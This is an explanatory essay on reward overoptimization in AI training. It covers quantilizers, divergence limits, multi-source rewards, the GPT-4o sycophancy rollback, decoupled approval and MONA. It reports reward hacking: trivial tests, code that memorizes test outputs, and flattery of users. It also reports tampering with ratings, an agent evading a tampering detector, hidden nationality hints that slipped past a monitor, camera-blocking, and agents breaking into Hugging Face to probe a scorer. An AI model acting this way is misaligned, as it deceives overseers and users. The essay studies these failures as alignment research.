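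Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning has no built-in cap on how much an answer's probability can grow, only the KL penalty or limit that developers add. Such a cap also limits the KL divergence, so an f-quantilizer is never more than log(1/f) nats from its base. But a limit on KL divergence does not cap the growth of each answer's probability. KL divergence is an average over the policy's answers, so a policy can make a rare answer thousands of times as probable while barely raising the divergence, provided that it still gives that answer only occasionally.

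Suppose a policy gives a one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

Best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats from the base policy and can at most double an answer's probability. This policy's KL divergence is less than half as large, but it makes one answer 10,000 times as probable.

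The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL divergence. It is the average of π(y)/π_base(y) over the optimized policy's answers, minus one, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If the optimized policy makes an answer 10,000 times as probable, the value averaged for that answer is 9.2 under KL and 10,000 under chi-squared. An f-quantilizer makes each of its answers 1/f times as probable, so its chi-squared divergence is 1/f − 1.

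The table shows how often, under each kind of limit, a policy could give the answer with a base rate of one in 10,000. In each row, the KL and chi-squared limits equal the quantilizer's divergence.

| Fraction f | Under the quantilizer's cap | Under the chi-squared limit | Under the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1/10 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 32% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 10% | 57% |

These are the worst cases each limit permits, and a trained policy may not reach them. It will tend toward them only if the reward model scores the rare answer so highly that it outweighs everything else the policy could do with the same budget.

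### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines that possibility. Its main theorems concern heavy-tailed scores, for which the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. With such scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the base is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof constructs a policy that gives answers scoring above t a total probability of c/t, so they contribute at least c to the average score. Suppose the base policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy raises the probability of these answers from one in a billion to 1%, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the probability rises to one in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by at least ten points in both cases, but nearly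 all the policy's answers are the same as before, so they are no more useful. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), a light tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

Two other theorems in the paper apply to quantilizers, which pick at random among base-policy answers scoring above a threshold. They describe what happens to true reward as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average true reward returns to the base policy's level, because almost every answer above a very high threshold scored that high through error. Quantilizing with a very small f can therefore be pointless as well as risky. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, true reward can grow without limit.

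Independence is essential to the optimistic result. The paper describes a case where true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large normal errors for answers within one standard deviation of the average. At high thresholds, nearly all the selected answers come from that middling group, so true reward stops rising. (The paper gives its limit as zero. The selection still favors the better answers within the group, however, so the limit should be one standard deviation above average.)

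*Catastrophic Goodhart* found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found one that scored only 1.9 points above the Llama texts' average and that the Llama model was extremely unlikely to produce. Using this string 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings, so rarer strings with higher scores may exist.

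Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, unless OpenAI's reward models differ from these two. The paper suggests instead that errors depend on quality, so that optimizing for errors also selects features that make answers worse. It also notes that training may not find the extreme low-divergence policies even where they exist. Bounding the reward would rule them out, but it can distort the goal in tasks such as stock trading, where rare huge gains and losses are real.

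### A guarantee from chi-squared limits

*Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee for chi-squared limits that has no KL counterpart in the paper. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the base policy's answers, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. Then for any optimized policy that gives only answers the base policy could give,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

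The proof splits the proxy into two parts, r times the true reward and √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. The error has mean zero under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise that mean by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Any proxy gain beyond the error's contribution must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores are normal. Choosing at random from the top half of answers gives a proxy gain of 0.80 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, so the true gain is at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8, or 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth gives a proxy gain of 1.76, but the divergence is 9 and the error could be as large as 1.80, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed, although the actual gain may well be larger than before. Unlike Taylor's guarantee, this bound requires some knowledge of the proxy's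 quality, but it can guarantee an improvement as well as a limit on harm.

The paper tested both penalties in RLHF, again using a gold reward model. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 (each the median of five runs). Having some penalty clearly helps, but the evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is weak, because the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation across runs with the KL penalty (0.27).

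In tasks with many steps, it mattered more whether the penalty compared individual actions or how often the policy reached each combination of state and action. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the base policy at each step by giving only slightly less insulin, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Quantilizers have the same difficulty with repeated choices. With a KL penalty on actions, the policy scored slightly worse than the base policy (−73.4, against −72.6). With a chi-squared penalty on how often it reached each combination of state and action, it scored −47.6. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a chatbot that writes single answers, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

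### Quantilizing by another name

Aouad and colleagues describe a fixed limit on divergence from a reference policy as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. Like quantilization, this recipe aims to improve on a trusted distribution without going too far from it, but a KL limit does not provide Taylor's guarantee. Best-of-n provides that guarantee even when it is used for another purpose. OpenAI used best-of-64 in WebGPT to get better answers, but this also meant that no kind of harm could become more than 64 times as frequent as under the base policy.

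*Correlated Proxies*, like Gao and colleagues, mentions quantilizers only as one approach among others, and its experiments compare only KL and chi-squared penalties. It recommends a chi-squared limit, which is arguably closer to quantilization than the usual KL penalty is, because it does more to prevent rare answers from becoming common.

Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Huang and others that is closer to quantilization. It changes how best-of-n selects an answer, using rejection sampling (drawing answers and accepting each with a certain probability) to keep the distribution of selected answers near the base policy's. Huang and others proved that the method is optimal in a certain sense and that drawing more samples does not make it worse. Yu and colleagues object that it is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model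 is likely to score them wrongly, and so rejects some that are better than the typical ones. Their own method, the penalty on unfamiliar answers, assesses each answer separately. The same objection applies to Taylor's quantilizer, which has no information to distinguish a brilliant answer from a corrupt one and so applies the same cap to both.

The developer must also decide how strict any such limit should be. Theorem 23 bases the threshold on the share of corrupt states, which nobody knows for a language model. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. A quantilizer following this rule would choose from about the top 1/(pM) of answers. With 100 relevant comparisons (pM = 100), it would choose from the top 1%, and with 10,000, from the top 0.01%. Developers can at least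 control M by collecting more comparisons, but they would still have to estimate p.

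## Different reward sources and separated feedback in practice

Quantilization is a way to work with a single unreliable reward. Everitt and colleagues preferred to give the agent more evidence where possible, from a mix of sources like those that teach people their values: pleasure and pain, watching others, stories, and their parents' judgments. Companies that train language models now use several kinds of reward, but they mostly assign different rewards to different tasks or add the rewards into one total, and neither arrangement lets one source correct another.

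### From rule models to verifiable rewards

Sparrow, a dialogue model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, learned from two kinds of human judgment. People picked the reply they preferred, and in separate conversations they tried to make the model break one of 23 written rules and reported whether it had. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the preferences and on the reports of rule-breaking.

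Meta's Llama 2 (2023) also had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. If a prompt was likely to draw a harmful answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15, only the safety score counted. Otherwise, only the helpfulness score counted. A high helpfulness score therefore couldn't offset a low safety score. But both reward models learned from human comparisons of answers and started from the same pretrained language models, so they probably shared some errors.

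Reasoning models introduced verifiable rewards, which are computed by a program instead of a learned scorer. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes a first version, R1-Zero, that learned only from such rewards. The programs compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, ran the model's code against test cases, and checked that the output followed a required format. DeepSeek said it left out neural reward models because they may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra computation and complicates the process. The first reason is essentially a concern about overoptimization.

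No program can grade an ordinary conversation, so DeepSeek brought back learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage of R1's training. It used them for only the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, in effect a form of early stopping, because it found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Newer recipes add rubric graders, which are language models that mark an answer on each item in a list of things a good answer should do. For the wine stain, the items might be whether the answer recommends cold water and whether it warns against undiluted bleach. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, also from 2025, describes programmed rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it describes a grader that uses a separate rubric for each prompt. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, from the same year, describes a model that grades its own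 answers against rubrics. Some of K2's rubric items are rules against opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good, which could raise the score without improving the answer.

### What each source can check

| Source | What it can check | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a known answer | Whether the final answer matches | Reach the right answer by guesswork or bad reasoning |
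| Program that runs tests | Whether code passes those tests | Write code that handles only the tested cases |
| Preference reward model | Whether people would probably like the answer | Add length, lists or confident invention |
| Rubric grader | Whether the answer has certain named features | Mention each item without dealing with it properly |
| User ratings | Whether actual users are pleased | Flatter them or agree with them |

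These sources fail in different ways. A reward model may overrate a padded solution to an equation, but the padding earns nothing from a program that checks only the final number. Verifiable rewards can also be exploited. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025) that a coding model with access to the tests can pass them all without solving the problem, by writing a program that recognizes each test case and returns the expected output.

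Everitt and colleagues advised more than using varied sources, since their majority vote needs several reports on the same state. The V3.2 recipe has several sources overall, but may use only one to judge the quality of any given answer. Mathematics problems go to a program and requests for advice go to a rubric grader, so if the grader overrates a piece of advice, there is no program to catch the error.

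K2's training comes closer to a real check because Moonshot keeps retraining the grader with results from tasks that have checkable answers, where a program can correct the grader's mistakes. It is uncertain whether the correction carries over to tasks without checkable answers. A grader could learn to recognize wrong arithmetic and still overrate a confident answer about a person's marriage.

### The GPT-4o rollback

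In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong and gives some unusually direct information about how a deployed system combines rewards.

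OpenAI trains its chat models on signals from several sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's resulting behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

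The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial in isolation. OpenAI believes that together the changes reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery under control. User ratings probably amplified the shift, since they can favor agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and published no weights, reward curves or experiment that removed one change at a time. The ratings are a plausible cause of the flattery, but the account does not establish how much they contributed.

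Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the test shared the reward's likely error.

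Some of OpenAI's expert testers disagreed with the numbers and thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", though their concerns were more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Their judgment was the source of feedback least likely to share the ratings' errors, but OpenAI overruled it because of the positive signals from users. The company later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let testers' concerns about behavior block a launch even when the measurements look good.

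OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would do less about flattery they continue to enjoy, because the evidence would still come from the people being flattered.

### Why adding rewards is not checking them

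Suppose a user plans to soak a wine-stained shirt in undiluted bleach and asks what the model thinks. A candid answer advises against it, and an agreeable answer praises the idea. Three reward sources score the two answers. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | Candid answer | Agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual check | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Preference reward model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| User ratings | 0.5 | 1.8 |
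| Sum | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sources that rank it first | 2 | 1 |

Two of the three sources score the candid answer higher, and it also wins when the answers are compared by their lowest scores. The agreeable answer has the higher sum because one very high score outweighs the other two. Training on the sum would teach the model to praise the bleach, even though most of the evidence was against it. Summing gives the most influence to the score that disagrees with the others, whereas in a cross-check that disagreement would be a reason to doubt it.

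Adding a new signal can also weaken the effect of an old one whose weight hasn't changed. Suppose the main signal and the new one are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 across the model's possible answers. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the main signal's correlation with the total reward falls from 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71. For light optimization, the gain in a quantity is proportional to its correlation with whatever training maximizes, so with the same KL budget, the main signal's score rises 29% less than it would if training used that signal alone. If the two signals have a correlation of −0.5, because users tend to like answers that score low on the main signal, the score rises only half as much as it would with the main signal alone. This is one possible explanation for the effect OpenAI described, though the real signals and weights may have been quite different.

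But replacing the sum with a vote would not always be right. The reports in the 2017 scheme all concern the same true reward, whereas a factual check and a user rating measure different things. If an answer is accurate but unwelcome, the two scores can differ without either being wrong. Developers add rewards partly because they want several qualities at once and must trade them off. To check sources against each other as well as combine them, a developer would need at least two for each quality, such as a rubric grader and a chemist for honesty about the bleach.

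A veto like the one in Llama 2 is a compromise that requires fewer resources. It stops a high usefulness score from compensating for a low safety score. But only one reward model supplies the safety score, and if that model scores a dangerous answer too highly, the veto is not triggered.

### Fresh labels during training

Developers can also collect new evidence during training by having people compare the current policy's answers and training a new reward model on those comparisons. This resembles one of the sources that Everitt and colleagues liked best, an occasional careful evaluation by a person. They thought such evaluations might come from safe states, such as a robot being back in its laboratory. Labelers who compare answers outside the training run are in a somewhat similar position, and they see the answers that the old reward model has begun to overrate.

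Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of fresh labels would add βd log k to the gold score. In the earlier invented example, with β = 0.2 and d = 4.48, each doubling of k adds 0.62.

| Rounds | Predicted gold score | KL divergence covered in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 20 nats |
| 2 | 1.52 | 5.0 nats |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.3 nats |
| 8 | 2.76 | 0.3 nats |

If each round needs the same number of comparisons, each further gain of 0.62 doubles the total labeling cost. The gain does not change α, so new labels do not recover what the policy loses by selecting on noise.

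The prediction is least reliable at the steep beginning of the curve, where each new round starts again and where the extra gain comes from. Gao and colleagues' formula fails for very short distances, and they left it for others to find where the failure begins.

For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches. Before each further round of tuning, it gathered new comparisons on the latest version of the model so that the reward model would stay accurate on the current policy's answers.

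Fresh labels only partly separate feedback from the agent. The labelers work apart from the policy, but they still judge the policy's answers, and an answer that misleads them in one round can mislead them in the next. New labels therefore correct the reward model's errors about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own errors. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update were also fresh human labels, given by users to answers from deployed models, and they still seem to have made the model more sycophantic.

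### When the agent can change its own score

A fixed reward model gives a padded answer the same inflated score throughout training, so the policy can find that error but can't make it larger. In reward tampering, however, the size of the error depends on what the agent does. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to make the user give high ratings more readily or want simpler things.

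GPT-4o's flattery is close to the boundary between exploiting a fault in the ratings and changing the ratings at their source. Flattering people who already enjoy it does the first, while gradually teaching users to expect praise would do the second. OpenAI's account provides evidence only of the first.

Everitt and colleagues assumed a fixed corruption function and left open what happens when the agent's actions can influence it. One can try to add tampering to their model by including the sensor's condition in the state. Suppose the house robot has ten rooms and can rewire its sensor so that every room reads 1. If each room counts as two states, one with an intact sensor and one with a rewired sensor, there are 20 states and the corruption function is fixed again.

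The old guarantees are then of little use, however. Ten of the 20 states may be corrupt, because a single act spoils the reading in every room. The robot would need reports from more than 20 states to outvote ten corrupt observers, and it has only 20. Quantilization is little better, since its bound allows a regret of up to 0.91 per step when half the states are corrupt. The 2017 remedies depend on corruption being rare, which may not hold when the agent itself can tamper.

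Better reward models do not solve this problem either. A more accurate model of a user's ratings will more accurately predict how manipulation affects those ratings, and will reward those effects. Gao and colleagues also warned that the measured curves may not apply to agents that manipulate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

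### Rating an action the agent did not take

Krakovna, Everitt and Legg, who co-wrote the corrupted-reward paper, also helped propose decoupled approval in 2020, in a paper by Uesato and colleagues. The proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary training, where an agent takes an action and then receives a rating of that same action. If the action interferes with the rating, the agent never receives a sound rating of it.

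A person could prevent this by rating every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait each time. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. Training adjusts only the query's probability. The query concerns the agent's current state, rather than a randomly chosen one as in the 2017 scheme, so the supervisor's effort goes to situations the agent meets.

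The supervisor gives each action an approval rating based on its expected long-term consequences. Training can therefore be myopic, meaning that it maximizes the approval of the current action and ignores later ratings.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. The agent currently does each half the time.

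| | True approval | Rating when the agent is rated on what it did | Average rating when the query is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the button looks nine points better than work. With a separate query, the bonus of 10 arrives half the time regardless of which action the query is about, so it adds 5 to both averages. Work still averages one point more than the button, which is the true difference.

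The proof generalizes this calculation. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in state s, and let c be the amount that the state after the agent's action adds to the rating. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, changes its parameters on average in proportion to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k)],

where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more probable. Because the agent draws k independently of the action that determines c, the part with c equals E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]. The second factor is zero, since probabilities must sum to one and a policy can't make all its actions more probable. The average update is therefore the one that uncorrupted approval would have produced. Individual ratings do become noisier. In the example, a query about work returns 1 half the time and 11 the other half.

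The argument works only if c is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues cite Theorem 11 to explain why they need an assumption like this, since no agent can learn if the corruption can take any form. They think the assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings. An example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion is good for people.

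They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores the agent's feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks encodes each rating, so an agent can alter the rating by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

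| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% of episodes to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that had no reason to tamper. The approval agents without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples, but they did not seek blocks out. The Q-learning version needs a correction for querying some actions more often than others, and without it the tampering rate was 19%.

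Most of the improvement came in the step from ordinary reinforcement learning to approval, before decoupling. That comparison favors approval, because the simulated supervisor took its ratings from a network trained on true rewards. This gave the approval agents expert advice on every action, which the ordinary agent lacked. The experiment therefore supports decoupling as a remedy for one kind of corruption when the supervisor already knows which actions are good. A human supervisor would find the job harder, because they would have to imagine the results of actions the agent didn't take.

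Another agent in the experiment learned to evade a tampering detector, much as agents learn to exploit the errors of a reward model. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, then penalized the agent and ended the episode whenever the network was more than 50% confident that tampering had occurred. When tested on a separate agent that had not trained against it, the detector caught every episode with tampering. The agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

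Decoupling does not correct an ordinary reward model's errors. If a reward model overrates padded answers, it will also overrate them as queries, so the corruption depends on the query and the proof no longer applies. In standard RLHF, the method has no tampering to prevent, because writing an answer cannot alter the separate program that scores it. Decoupling would matter more for agents that act on computers where they can reach their scores, logs or supervisors.

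### Approving a plan without waiting for its results

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), from Google DeepMind, also relies on approval and myopic training, but it is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues define this as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and none of them is enough alone. For example, an early step might spoil the evaluation of a later one.

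Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA chooses an action for

its immediate reward + the overseer's approval of it,

and leaves out later rewards. The approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be. An agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. A step that secretly prepares a later hack earns nothing from the hack, so training has no reason to reinforce it. The overseer does not need to detect the hack or even know that it is possible.

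Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether rewards from later steps affected earlier steps.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher observed reward than the model trained with MONA, but scored lower on a separate set of good tests. The model was already skilled at such problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this may have affected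 what it learned.

The second setting was a made-up loan office. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model soon exceeded the best score possible without nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to hint at nationality through tone. Given the same finances, it summarized an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and MONA's did not.

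A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training began. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them.

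The third setting was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, earning the reward twice. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by approval, did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent did the task without learning to block the camera.

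How the overseer arrives at the approval mattered a great deal. In the loan office, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on results: a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The hidden hints came back because the frozen copy responded to the tone of the summaries. Like decoupled approval, this design separates the agent from the source of its feedback, but the feedback still depended on the outcome. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hints, correctly forecast a high score and bid up the approval without telling anyone why.

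Even when MONA works, it can make good strategies harder to learn. AlphaGo once made a Go move that human experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. The method makes sense only where a bad surprise would matter more than a good one. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems and would first improve the monitoring and detection of reward hacking.

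MONA also doesn't help when a model can hack the reward in a single step. Training a chatbot on single answers already optimizes only one step ahead, so MONA would change nothing, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a failure it cannot solve. Decoupled approval would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery either, because people who like a flattering answer will approve of it whether or not the model has just given them one.
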